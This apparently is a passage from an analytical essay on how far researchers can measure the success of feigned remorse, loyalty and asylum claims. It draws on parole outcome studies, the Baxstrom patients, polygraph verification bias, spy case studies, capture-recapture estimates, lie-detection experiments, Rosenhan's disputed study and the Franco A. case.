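Laqueur and Copus could not compare commissioners because their data did not identify who the commissioners were. They could still observe some of the missing outcomes, since many prisoners whom the board refuses are eventually freed when their sentences end.

They built a model from 4,168 men whom the board had released between 2012 and 2015. It used 91 variables, including age, sentence and arrest history, to predict whether police would arrest a man within three years for any offense, or for a violent felony in particular. They then applied it to 6,784 people who had been refused parole in the same period and later left prison when their sentences expired.

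The model predicted arrests in general about as accurately for this group as for the men on parole. It predicted that 9 per cent would be arrested for a violent felony, but 11.7 per cent were. That is about 180 people, or 30 per cent, more than predicted.

The men had usually left prison about nine months after their last hearing, so they might have become less dangerous in that time. Laqueur and Copus thought nine months was too short for a large change, especially since the men were 38 on average and past the age at which crime falls most steeply. They also found no sign that men who waited longer between their last hearing and release were arrested less.

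A change in the board's policy provided another test. The release rate rose from an average of 20 per cent in 2012–2015 to 31 per cent in 2017, after press criticism and the appointment of new commissioners. The prisoners seemed to have changed little, so about a third of the men released in 2017 would probably have stayed in prison under the earlier policy. The change was similar to moving the same applicants from a strict official to a lenient one.

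This time the model correctly predicted the rate of arrests for violent offences, at 3 per cent within a year. For arrests of all kinds, it predicted 15 per cent, but the actual rate was 17.6 per cent. If the additional men accounted for the whole difference, their arrest rate was about 50 per cent higher than predicted.

| Group | Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused parole, released when the sentence expired | Violent felony arrest within three years | 9% | 11.7% |
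| Released in 2017 under the more lenient policy | Violent felony arrest within one year | 3% | 3% |
| Released in 2017 under the more lenient policy | Any arrest within one year | 15% | 17.6% |

Both tests leave out some prisoners who matter for the study of remorse. A man serving 15 years to life may spend decades trying to convince commissioners that he is sorry, but his sentence has no expiry date, so if the board keeps refusing him, he never joins the group of 6,784.

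Laqueur and Copus took their data from hearing calendars and criminal records, which don't show whether a prisoner seemed remorseful, but the results still offer an indirect test of commissioners' judgement. If commissioners could tell true remorse from false, true remorse made violence much less likely, and they decided cases accordingly, the men they refused should have been far more violent than released men with similar records. But the refused men's rate of violent arrest was only 2.7 percentage points higher than the model predicted, and their overall arrest rate was no higher than predicted.

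The 2.7-point difference might have nothing to do with judgements of remorse. Commissioners could have read about fights in prison that the researchers' data did not include. Men who served their whole sentence may also have had less supervision than the parolees whose records were used to train the model. If commissioners did recognise false remorse, this did little to make their decisions safer, either because remorse is a poor guide to future violence or because they gave it little weight.

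Laqueur and Copus suspected that the board gave more weight to the original crime than to future danger. They found that released and refused men had similar predicted risks, and that people convicted of the gravest crimes often had low arrest rates afterwards. They estimated that the board could have raised its release rate from 20 to 49 per cent without increasing arrests, even if the refused men's true risk was twice as high as predicted.

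If impressions of sincerity hardly affected the board's decisions, feigners would have obtained parole about as often as anyone else with a similar crime and record. Their success rate might then have been close to the overall release rate of 20 per cent, and would have risen above 40 per cent by 2018 because the board released more people, without feigners becoming any better at deception.

That estimate would be wrong if feigners' crimes or records differed from those of other prisoners, or if commissioners relied on sincerity in close cases. To check it, a board would have to record each commissioner's opinion of the prisoner's remorse before deciding. Researchers could then compare decisions about men with similar records, and later compare their arrests. This would show whether apparent remorse helps a prisoner get out and predicts his conduct, but some of that remorse would still be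 false.

### Patients moved by court order

In the New York study, refused prisoners went free one by one as their sentences ended. In 1966, after the US Supreme Court decided *Baxstrom v. Herold*, New York transferred 967 patients as a group from maximum-security hospitals run by its prison department to ordinary civil mental hospitals. Many later returned to the community. According to Steadman, one of the researchers who followed them, two psychiatrists had signed documents stating that each patient was mentally ill and dangerous.

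Four years later, few of them were in prison or back in a secure hospital. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) gives these figures:

| Situation after four years | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| In a civil mental hospital | About half |
| In the community | 27% |
| Dead | 14% |
| In a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane | 3% |

*Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) found that 26 of the 967 patients returned to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970. They tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records than the rest, but the researchers found no characteristic that significantly distinguished them.

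Steadman reports that for every patient who proved assaultive, about four others whom the psychiatrists had called dangerous did not. He acknowledges that others disputed this conclusion, sometimes fiercely. A later review he quotes found that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence, even among institutionalised people who had been violent before.

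The 3 per cent figure understates how dangerous the patients would have been if the court had simply released them. After four years, about half were still in hospital, where staff could watch them and they had fewer opportunities for crime. Only about 260 were living in the community. The high number of deaths suggests that many patients were old or ill, which may also have kept them from violence. The four-to-one ratio is better evidence, because it refers to assaults rather than to where the patients ended up.

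The transfers avoided a problem that affects every study of parolees. Parolees have usually convinced a board to release them, so they may include an unusually large number of people who perform well in front of one. The Baxstrom ruling applied to patients whether or not they had made a good impression on anyone, so researchers could see what happened to people whom psychiatrists had wanted to keep in secure hospitals.

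But the psychiatrists had assessed how dangerous the patients were, and nobody had sorted them by whether they seemed sincere or seemed to be pretending. The study therefore shows how wrong officials can be about people they refuse to release, but not how often they mistake honest people for feigners. The same limitation would apply to Thornberry and Jacoby's similar study in Pennsylvania, which Steadman says followed patients from Farview State Hospital after a federal court decided *Dixon v. Attorney General* in 1971.

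These cases also help explain why officials may keep overestimating danger. A psychiatrist who recommends releasing a man will hear about it if he kills someone, but a harmless man kept in a secure hospital on a psychiatrist's recommendation has no chance to show that it was wrong. The number of such men among the 967 became known only because of a court order.

### Refused asylum applicants and security applicants

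Asylum authorities could in principle learn from what happens to applicants they refuse and send home. If many were later arrested or tortured, the officers must have misjudged at least some claims. But what happens to a person after return is a poor test of whether their account was true.

An honest applicant may return safely because the government has lost interest in him, the local police chief who beat him has retired, or he has moved to another city. He may also have been lucky. A 10 per cent chance of persecution can be enough for asylum in the United States. If 100 people who each faced that risk returned, about 90 would come to no harm, although all 100 had deserved protection.

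A liar can also come to harm. An ordinary gang may rob and kill a man who invented a political past, or the authorities may arrest him because they discover he applied for asylum abroad. In the second case, he may have been in danger even though his account was false.

Harm after return can still be useful evidence that an applicant was honest, and it is usually better evidence than safety is that an applicant lied. Suppose an authority sends home 50 honest applicants, each with a 10 per cent chance of persecution, and 50 liars, each with a 2 per cent chance of similar treatment. About five honest people and one liar would be harmed, so about five in six of those harmed would be honest. Among the 94 who were safe, 45 would be honest and 49 would be liars, so safety would hardly change the original one-in-two chance that an applicant was honest.

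The authority could use these numbers only if it knew the two risks, and learning them would require reliable information about both honest and dishonest people after return. It would also have to find the returned applicants. People hiding from the police have good reason to avoid anyone asking questions, and those who are dead or in prison may be impossible to reach. If investigators lose touch with 30 of the 100, they can't assume that those 30 fared as well as the people they found.

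Investigators who ask officials in the home country might reveal that someone had sought asylum, which could create the danger they wanted to measure. An organisation with trusted local contacts might learn more than a government could about whether people were safe. But to find out whether an applicant had told the truth, it would need to locate the witnesses or records that were missing at his interview.

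A prisoner refused parole can still be released when his sentence ends, but an applicant refused security clearance doesn't automatically gain access to secrets later. Researchers could look at his honesty in other jobs instead, but a man who never steals from a shop might still sell military plans for enough money.

Researchers could learn more from people whom one agency refused and another later cleared, provided the second agency was not simply acting on new information. This would be similar to comparing a strict official with a lenient one. But even a large group might include too few spies to produce a useful result. If spies were as common in it as in the National Research Council's imaginary workforce, ten in every 10,000, a group of 1,000 would contain about one spy, and the agency that cleared him might never find out.

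## Whether exposed deceivers resemble those never exposed

When a security agency discovers a spy, researchers can study how he got past the vetters. What they learn applies to undiscovered spies only if those spies resemble the ones who are caught. The two groups may differ, because whatever made a spy easy to catch may also make him atypical.

Polygraph research has examined this problem most closely. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and the electrical activity of the skin during questioning, and an examiner judges from the readings whether the person is lying. To measure how often examiners are right in real criminal cases, researchers need suspects whose guilt is certain, and how they choose those suspects can determine the result.

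### How confessions inflate accuracy

Many field studies use the confession criterion, counting a suspect as guilty if he confessed and as innocent if someone else confessed to the crime. But whether a suspect confesses depends partly on the test result. Examiners interrogate suspects who fail, and some then confess. A guilty suspect who passes usually faces no interrogation and has little reason to confess, so the examiner's mistake is left out of the study.

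Suppose 100 guilty people take the test, 80 fail, and half of those who fail confess. The researcher now has 40 verified cases, all of them failures, and concludes that the test catches 100 per cent of guilty people when it catches 80 per cent. This method would also give a score of 100 per cent to an examiner who tossed a coin.

| | Polygraph | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people tested | 100 | 100 |
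| Fail | 80 | 50 |
| Confess when interrogated | 40 | 25 |
| Verified cases that had failed | 40 of 40 | 25 of 25 |
| Measured accuracy on the guilty | 100% | 100% |
| True accuracy on the guilty | 80% | 50% |

Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, makes the coin-toss argument about a 1989 study by Murray of 552 criminal suspects. Examiners judged 239 of them deceptive, and 104 of those confessed. Later confessions by other people cleared three of the suspects judged deceptive and 18 of those judged truthful. Murray counted the three as the only errors and reported an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. That figure counted the judgements of the other 427 suspects as correct, although nobody had independently established whether those suspects were guilty.

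Flipping a coin would have misclassified about half of the 21 cleared suspects as deceptive. By Murray's method, that would be 10 or 11 errors in 552, or an accuracy of about 98 per cent. The polygraph did better than a coin on these suspects, but there are too few of them to support a claim of near-perfection. They may also be a biased sample, because if an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may stop looking for the culprit whose confession would have cleared him.

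Examiners' own experience can mislead them in the same way. Ruscio cites a polygrapher who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake", but the polygrapher would seldom have heard about a guilty person who passed.

In practice, some guilty people who pass also confess, so the bias is usually less extreme. The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Thirty per cent of those who fail confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass, which gives 60 verified failures and 10 verified passes. A study of only these verified cases would report that the test catches 86 per cent of the guilty, when the true figure is 67 per cent.

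The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely a guilty person is to enter the study if he fails. Let r be that ratio, which is 3 in the council's example, let m be the share of verified guilty people who failed, and let t be the true share of all guilty people who fail. Then:

t = m ÷ (m + r × (1 − m))

If a study finds that 90 per cent of its verified guilty suspects failed, the true figure could be any of these:

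| How much likelier the guilty who fail are to enter the study (r) | True share of the guilty who fail (t) |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 47% |

When r is infinite, as in the example where nobody who passed confessed, m is always 100 per cent and the study gives no information about t. Correcting the result requires r, which can't be calculated without knowing how many guilty people passed and were never found out.

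### Do the guilty who confess react more strongly?

The best-known attempt to deal with the problem is Patrick and Iacono's 1991 study of police cases in Vancouver, *Validity of the Control Question Polygraph Test*. According to *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002), Patrick and Iacono narrowed 402 possible cases to 89 in which they considered the truth as certain as it could be. The suspect was guilty in 52 of these and innocent in the other 37. Scorers who knew nothing else about the cases judged 98 per cent of the guilty correctly but did little better than chance with the innocent.

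Patrick and Iacono also found that suspects who confessed after the test tended to have strongly deceptive readings. Critics of the confession criterion would expect this, since it means the guilty suspects who confess are the ones the test detects most easily. The 98 per cent could therefore reflect how cases entered the sample, but it could also be roughly right, because an excellent test would produce the same figure.

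Researchers even disagreed about which suspects had lied. In one Vancouver case, a man failed a polygraph test when asked whether he had stolen a diamond ring. He still denied stealing it but admitted that his brother had, and that he had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the result as an error because he was not the thief. Honts, another polygraph researcher, argued that the man had intended to deceive the examiner about the theft. Parole commissioners face a similar difficulty with a prisoner who is sorry for some of what he did and evasive about the rest.

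Krapohl and colleagues tested the criticism that confession cases are unusually easy. If it is right, guilty people who confess should have more deceptive readings than guilty people who don't. The researchers searched the files of the US Army's criminal investigators, who conducted 3,349 polygraph examinations between January 1995 and early February 1997. They compared 177 guilty suspects who had confessed with 61 whose guilt was revealed only by other evidence, such as urine tests or surveillance tapes. A computer scored the readings, so the scores could not reflect an examiner's knowledge of the case.

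The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. According to counts reconstructed from the study's test statistics, the computer correctly flagged 135 of the 177 confessors (76 per cent) and 47 of the other 61 (77 per cent), with inconclusive readings counted as misses. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so a moderate bias could still exist, but the large bias that critics feared did not appear in the Army's files.

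Army practice may explain part of this. Investigators normally interrogated suspects some days before the polygraph examination, and those who confessed then usually never took the test. That left fewer people inclined to confess among those tested, so the ones who did confess may have resembled the Army's other guilty suspects more than confessors elsewhere resemble theirs. Krapohl and colleagues accept that their conclusion applies only to agencies with similar practices.

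A more basic limitation is that the Army had caught everyone in both groups. Examiners had judged 884 of the 3,349 examinations truthful. Some of the people who passed were presumably guilty, and if they never confessed and no tape or laboratory result exposed them, they appear in neither group. The study is good evidence that guilty people who confess resemble those whom investigators catch by other means, but it can't show that either group resembles the guilty people who escaped.

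Krapohl and colleagues support their conclusion with three earlier studies, but all three have a similar gap. Raskin and others compared confirmed cases from the US Secret Service with 20 unconfirmed ones. People who had confessed scored about 20 per cent further in the deceptive direction than people whom examiners had judged deceptive without confirmation. Krapohl and colleagues call that difference trivial because the unconfirmed scores were still well beyond the threshold for failing. But everyone in this comparison had failed the test, so it leaves out guilty people who passed. Horvath gave ten police examiners 112 sets of readings, half verified by confession, and found no difference in how they judged the two halves, but he could not say how often they were right about the unverified half. Honts graded cases by the strength of the independent evidence and found no link with the scores,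 but nobody can tell whether the test was right in a case with no independent evidence.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph field studies tend to overestimate accuracy. Its committee found only seven that met its minimum standards, covering 582 tests, and wrote that it was "unable to place a great deal of faith in this small body of work". The Office of Technology Assessment had already warned the US Congress in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) that the cases in field studies might not be representative.

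The seven studies of real suspects had a median accuracy index of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.86 in laboratory studies of student volunteers. The council thought that both figures were probably too high for ordinary use. It pointed to medicine, where new diagnostic tests often perform worse in general practice than in their first trials. One cause is verification bias. When doctors order further examinations only after a positive result, they miss the disease in patients who wrongly tested negative.

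The psychologist Lykken proposed a way to avoid this. The FBI would test suspects as usual but put the results aside without interrogating anyone, and a panel would later decide who was guilty from the other evidence. The panel would then be as likely to discover a guilty person who had passed as one who had failed. Krapohl and colleagues consider the idea impractical, because the FBI is unlikely to ignore one of its tools while it has serious crimes to solve. The proposal would also leave out any case the panel could not settle.

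### What research on known spies can show

Much of what is publicly known about American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. The US Defense Department set it up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had betrayed secrets for 20 years. The first in the centre's series of espionage studies, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covers 117 people. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 and groups them by when they began to spy.

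| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities intercepted them before they passed anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| One to just under five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

In this sample, 44 per cent failed to pass anything or spied for less than a year. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 18 per cent in the latest, which Herbig calls a "heartening finding for counterespionage".

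The decline may be real, but the method of counting would produce some of it anyway. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, when the study ends. Someone who began in 1995 and was still undetected in 2015 would not appear in it at all. Robert Lipka, who had worked for the National Security Agency, was arrested in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. The 1990s may look better than the 1960s partly because investigators have had less time to discover spies from the 1990s who, like Lipka, went undetected for decades. Herbig notes that some of the 36 people added since the 2008 edition had begun spying much earlier.

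Lipka's case comes from *Treason 101*, an undated US government training leaflet, which also describes how the authorities catch spies. A source connected with the foreign intelligence service, such as a defector, exposed about half of the arrested Americans who had held security clearances. Others were caught through routine surveillance, a tip from a friend or spouse, or their own mistakes. The leaflet is meant to discourage employees from spying, so it emphasises the ways of getting caught.

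Each of these routes tends to expose a particular kind of spy. Routine surveillance catches people who approach the places that the FBI watches. According to Herbig, contacting a foreign embassy was the most common way to volunteer, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched likely embassies and tried to tap their telephones. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, describe a soldier, Daniel Richardson, who telephoned the Soviet embassy after a demotion and offered to sell defence information. The FBI intercepted the call, and agents posing as Soviet intelligence officers met him. An engineer, Thomas Cavanagh, also offered secrets to an undercover FBI agent.

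People recruited by a foreign service did much better. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that all but one of them passed information. Recruits didn't have to telephone an embassy, and the service could teach them how to communicate safely. If that training also helps recruits avoid exposure altogether, the data will underrepresent them, and known spies will be clumsier on average than spies as a whole.

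Defectors expose skilful spies as well as careless ones, but only those who worked for the defector's own service and whom he knew about. In the group that began spying before 1980, 83 per cent of attempted or actual deliveries were to the Soviet Union or its allies. The Soviet Union was probably the main customer for American secrets, but the share may also be high because defectors were less likely to expose other countries' spies.

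Which spies get caught can also affect what researchers learn about spies' characters. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of known American spies showed at least one of the warning signs in the federal guidelines for clearances. Suppose 50 of 100 spies have such signs, and investigators catch 40 of them because debts and heavy drinking attract attention. If investigators catch only 10 of the other 50, 80 per cent of the known spies will show warning signs, although only half of all spies do.

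The same caution applies to motives. Taylor and Snow studied 139 Americans officially charged with spying and found money was the main motive for 55 per cent and ideology for 24 per cent. Ideology had almost disappeared as a motive since 1980. But a spy who takes no money has no unexplained wealth for colleagues to notice, and many of Cuba's double agents reportedly worked unpaid. Taylor and Snow recognised a related problem with spies who betrayed secrets for friendship or love. Their list included only people who had given in and been caught, and they believed a full record of Soviet attempts at seduction would be much longer.

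Government policy also affects which spies become publicly known. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute from the mid-to-late 1970s. They write that nobody can know from public sources how many spies the government has identified but kept secret or decided not to prosecute, let alone how many it has never identified. Later editions of their research cover more kinds of offence, such as leaks to the press and breaches of export controls, so the increase from 117 to 209 cases does not measure the growth of spying.

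### Why the spy studies give no success rate

Researchers cannot calculate how often feigned loyalty gets past vetters without knowing which spies were already disloyal when they applied for clearance. Most known spies apparently were not, since Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people seek access to secrets in order to betray them. About a quarter of the spies in their study had no clearance when they began spying, either because they had not been vetted or because they had lost their clearance.

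The finding that few applicants intend to spy depends on the same incomplete record. Someone a foreign service trained before he applied might be much harder to discover than an employee who began spying for money after ten years in the job. Taylor and Snow deliberately left most such trained agents out of their study. They included foreign agents who had come to the United States to penetrate its security organisations only if the agents had become citizens and been caught.

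Repeat vetting provides a clearer test, because an employee who is already spying must feign loyalty to keep his clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff found that at least six Americans passed a screening and kept their clearances while spying, which makes them successful feigners on any definition. They add that such vetting is not designed to detect ongoing espionage and has not detected any. If routine reviews had exposed other spies, prosecutors would probably have made some of the cases public, so the lack of known cases suggests that spies often pass. But a spy who feared a review could have resigned before it, or an agency could have quietly dismissed him for a lesser offence without learning that he was a spy.

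Taylor and Snow write that fewer than 0.001 per cent of people with access to classified information ever commit treason. Their list excludes undetected traitors, and a count of known traitors can support a minimum for treason but no maximum. Even a correct figure would not show how often feigned loyalty succeeds, because it would only measure how rare spies are among people with access.

### Estimating the number who escape

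Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Investigators can use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of people. Suppose that one source exposes 30 spies and a separate source exposes 20, and that six names appear on both lists. The first source found six of the 20 people on the second list, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all spies, its 30 names are 30 per cent of the total, and there must be 100 spies:

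30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different names (30 + 20 − 6), so 56 spies remain undiscovered. The method appears to supply the exposure rate, 44 per cent in this example, that the records of parole boards, asylum authorities and security agencies lack.

The estimate is sensitive to chance because it depends on a small number of shared names. If four names had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 150; with nine, it would have been 67.

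A worse difficulty is that the method assumes every spy is equally likely to appear on a given list. If there were another 100 spies so well hidden that neither source could find them, the lists would still contain 30 and 20 names with six in common, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true number would be 200.

The estimate is also too low when hiding is merely easier for some spies than for others. Suppose 40 careless spies each have a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and 160 careful ones each have a 5 per cent chance. Each list will contain about 28 names, 20 careless and eight careful. About ten people will appear on both lists, nearly all of them careless, and this large overlap will lower the estimate to about 75 instead of 200.

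Some pairs of lists instead make the estimate too high. Suppose a foreign service runs 100 agents, a defector names 30 of them, and the FBI finds 20 spies by watching embassies. If ten of those 20 were arrested before they reached the foreign service, the defector couldn't have named them. He might name three of the other ten, and the estimate would then be 30 × 20 ÷ 3, or 200, although the service had only 100 agents.

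An asylum authority could try this with approved applicants, comparing those exposed by checks abroad with those exposed by a prosecuted preparer's files. An applicant who wrote his own story about events that nobody could verify would probably be on neither list, so the estimate would be least reliable for the deception that is hardest to detect. It would also leave out liars whose applications officials had refused.

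### Opening the other side's files

A foreign intelligence service's records can reveal many agents at once, including some nobody suspected. Suppose the files name 200 agents, 50 of whom the target country had already identified. The exposure rate before the files opened was 25 per cent, and investigators could compare those 50 with the other 150 to see whether they were typical.

American codebreakers gained partial access of this kind when the Venona project began to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s. The results stayed secret for decades. Taylor and Snow note that prosecutors tried the atomic spy Julius Rosenberg without mentioning the most damaging evidence against him, because disclosing it would have compromised sensitive methods. A historian relying only on the trial would have misjudged both how strong the case was and how the government had found him.

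Herbig and Wiskoff estimate that several dozen Americans spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and several hundred during the Second World War, and that the number fell sharply in the early Cold War. The wartime figure alone is comparable to the 209 people Herbig found for the seven decades after 1947. The Soviet network may really have been much larger during the war, when the two countries were allies. But historians also have better evidence about those years, which may explain part of the difference.

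Decrypted telegrams give only a partial list of agents. Codebreakers could read only some of the telegrams, which usually referred to agents by cover names, and investigators never matched some of those names to real people. The identified agents may have been those whom the telegrams described in most detail or whom the FBI already suspected, which would again make the known group unrepresentative. An intelligence service could also change an agent's cover name, so a count of unidentified names can include the same person twice.

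The records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which the CIA obtained after the East German state collapsed, contained real names. But the card index also covered people the service had only taken an interest in, and investigators needed other files to establish who had worked for it. Counting every card as a spy would greatly exaggerate the number of successful deceivers.

Researchers could calculate a success rate for feigned loyalty from files like these only if the files also included people the service sent but the vetters rejected. A list of active agents omits them.

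## What tests with known deceivers can show

Researchers who arrange a deception themselves know who lied, just as a foreign intelligence service knows which agents it sent. They don't need a confession, arrest or review to find out, but the people they recruit may not behave like real applicants and officials.

### Lies told in a laboratory

In the usual experiment, some people tell the truth, others lie on instruction, and strangers judge which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people without special training or technical aids judged 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truthful statements but only 47 per cent of the lies.

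A lie in these experiments therefore succeeded 53 per cent of the time, if success means that a judge believed it. Judges believed truthful speakers only slightly more often, 61 per cent of the time. If an official saw 100 applicants, 20 of them lying, and approved everyone he believed, at these rates he would approve about 11 liars and 49 honest people. Liars would make up 18 per cent of the people he approved, slightly less than their 20 per cent share of the applicants.

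Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo found, experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than other people at assessing the same statements. The experts were more suspicious, but in studies where participants caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. A few researchers have reported unusually skilled groups, including Secret Service agents. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* notes that critics regard those results as a statistical fluke. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 247 samples found negligible differences in ability between individuals.

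Evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make lies easier to detect. In experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had an incentive to be believed. Across the wider literature, motivation made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did make speakers seem less honest. Bond and DePaulo suspect that this happens to truthful people too, because anyone who fears disbelief starts to look like the popular image of a liar. A truthful refugee could suffer from this as much as an impostor.

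### Student liars and real applicants

A volunteer who lies for an experiment has an easier task than an applicant in some ways. He has the researcher's permission, usually needs to keep up the lie for only a few minutes, and will not go back to prison if he fails. The experiment's judges have no file on him and often can't question him. A parole commissioner can compare a prisoner's account with old transcripts, and an asylum officer can ask for details that an impostor has not prepared. Officials with such material may do better than 54 per cent. The experiments give some support for this, since judges did no better than guessing from silent video but slightly better when they could also hear the speaker.

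Real applicants have other advantages over liars in experiments. Experimenters assign lies to good and bad liars alike, but an applicant who expects to fail can decide not to try. He may also have months to prepare, and experiments found planned lies slightly harder to detect. Bond and DePaulo point out that deceivers who can choose where to lie should go where people are most trusting. Because some differences between experiments and real hearings favour the official and others favour the applicant, nobody knows whether the laboratory rate is too high or too low for real hearings.

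Most of this research also concerns statements about facts or feelings, whereas parole boards and vetters need to know what a person intends to do. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports an experiment in which observers judging intentions did worse than chance. Two earlier studies found accuracy of 70 per cent or more, but one used only two observers.

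### Fabricated remorse

In 2011 ten Brinke, Porter and colleagues published an experiment on false remorse. They filmed people describing their own real misdeeds with either genuine or pretended remorse. Their university, UBC Okanagan, reports that ten Brinke analysed nearly 300,000 frames and found that the pretenders showed a greater range of emotions and were more likely to show anger and contempt. According to Medical Xpress (2011), the participants were students, and the pretenders also hesitated more and switched more often between positive and negative emotions without a neutral expression in between.

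These differences are averages from frame-by-frame analysis, so they do not show whether a commissioner at a hearing would notice them or how often the pretence would succeed. Even a sign that commissioners could see might mislead them. If 60 per cent of pretenders and 40 per cent of sincere prisoners hesitated noticeably, and one prisoner in five was pretending, nearly three-quarters of those who hesitated would be sincere.

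The truth is also less certain here than in an experiment about facts. The researchers could ask a student to fake remorse, but when the remorse was supposed to be real, they presumably had to take the student's word for it.

### Rosenhan's false patients

Covert applicants can test officials during their ordinary work, without the officials' knowledge. In a 1973 paper, the Stanford professor David Rosenhan described sending healthy people to psychiatric hospitals, where they claimed to hear voices. He reported that eight people gained admission to 12 hospitals between 1969 and 1972, each time with a diagnosis of mental disorder, and that staff never detected the deception, according to Simply Psychology's *Rosenhan Experiment*. They stayed for an average of 19 days, according to a psychiatrist's account in The Hospitalist.

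Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be a 100 per cent success rate, but the sample is small. If the true rate were only 78 per cent, 12 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Some volunteers must also have gone to more than one hospital, so a persuasive person could count more than once.

Rosenhan may not have reported his results honestly. The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated the study for her book *The Great Pretender*. According to a review in Undark (2019), she concluded that he had misrepresented and probably fabricated some of the data. She could find only two of the volunteers he had recruited, and their accounts differed from his in meaningful ways. His description of his own stay as a false patient also didn't match his medical records. In *Rosenhan revisited*, Scull (2023) uses records that Cahalan shared with him and calls the study "successful scientific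 fraud".

One volunteer, Lando, found his hospital calming and thought it helped people. Rosenhan dropped him from the study, according to a post on the political blog Hot Air, *Influential Stanford study of psychiatric hospitals may have been fabricated* (2019). This did not raise the reported success rate, because doctors had misdiagnosed Lando with schizophrenia too. But a researcher who leaves out one inconvenient volunteer might also leave out another whom a hospital turned away. If Rosenhan had given someone else a list of everyone he planned to send before the study began, others could have checked whether he left anyone out.

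Even accurate figures would be a poor guide to asylum or parole decisions. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, explains that people generally presume others are telling the truth until something makes them suspicious. A psychiatrist has little reason to expect a healthy stranger to invent voices, and sending away someone who really hears them could be dangerous. An asylum officer has more reason to be suspicious, knowing that some applicants lie.

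Rosenhan also reported that he warned one hospital's staff to expect false patients, and that they rated 41 of 193 patients as likely fakes, although he had sent none. If that is true, and none of the 193 was faking independently, the warning led staff to suspect about one genuine patient in five. Because he sent no false patients, the exercise can't show whether suspicious staff would have caught one.

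### A soldier posing as a Syrian

The German army officer Franco A. tested the asylum system himself. The Higher Regional Court Frankfurt (2022) found that he wanted to show how easily he could live under a false identity as a refugee and draw benefits. On 29 December 2015 he put on old clothes, darkened his face with make-up, dyed his beard and registered as a Christian Syrian who had lost his passport. The asylum agency interviewed him in November 2016 and granted him protection on 16 December.

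Franco A. knew only basic Arabic and claimed to speak only French. DW's *Franco A* (2018) reports that the agency held his hearing in French, and that he kept his full-time army job several hundred kilometres away while drawing benefits. The agency later admitted "blatant mistakes" but found no evidence that its staff had deliberately manipulated the case.

Franco A.'s success is a single case and only weak evidence of the success rate, because one attempt could succeed even if 19 in 20 such attempts failed. The public would also probably have heard much less about him if an interviewer had turned him away.

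The case is more useful for showing how a false claim can pass. Franco A. got through an interview with hardly any Arabic. The interviews in the later German reviews are therefore good evidence against false claims of nationality only if the interviewers really tested people's knowledge of Syria.

The agency did not expose him later either. Austrian police arrested him in February 2017 when he tried to retrieve a pistol he had hidden at Vienna airport. His fingerprint then matched the one he had given while posing as a Syrian, according to ASIS International's *How the Franco A. Case Changed the Way Germany Confronts Extremism*.

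DW reports that the agency then checked 2,000 cases of Syrian and Afghan refugees and gave the all-clear on security standards. The all-clear's value as evidence depends on how many impostors the checkers would have recognised. If the agency had added 20 invented cases to the 2,000, the all-clear would have been good evidence if the checkers had found 18 of them, and very weak evidence if they had found two.

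### Why planned tests are rare

The Frankfurt court that convicted Franco A. of preparing a serious violent offence also convicted him of fraud, because he had knowingly taken benefits he had no right to. A researcher who posed as a refugee without permission could face a similar fraud charge, so the asylum authority would have to approve the test. Its managers would then risk publicising their own failures.

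A false applicant also takes up an interview slot that a real refugee is waiting for. If officers learn that some applicants are testers, they may start to disbelieve honest people, as the staff of the warned hospital reportedly did. Keeping the programme secret would avoid this, but it would mean experimenting on the officers without their consent.

Testing a parole board would be harder still. A planted prisoner would need a believable crime, a prison record and perhaps a victim who could attend the hearing. Researchers could instead ask a real prisoner to feign remorse, but if he succeeded, the board might release a dangerous man. If the researchers told the board in time to stop his release, the board would have good reason to distrust him at his next hearing.

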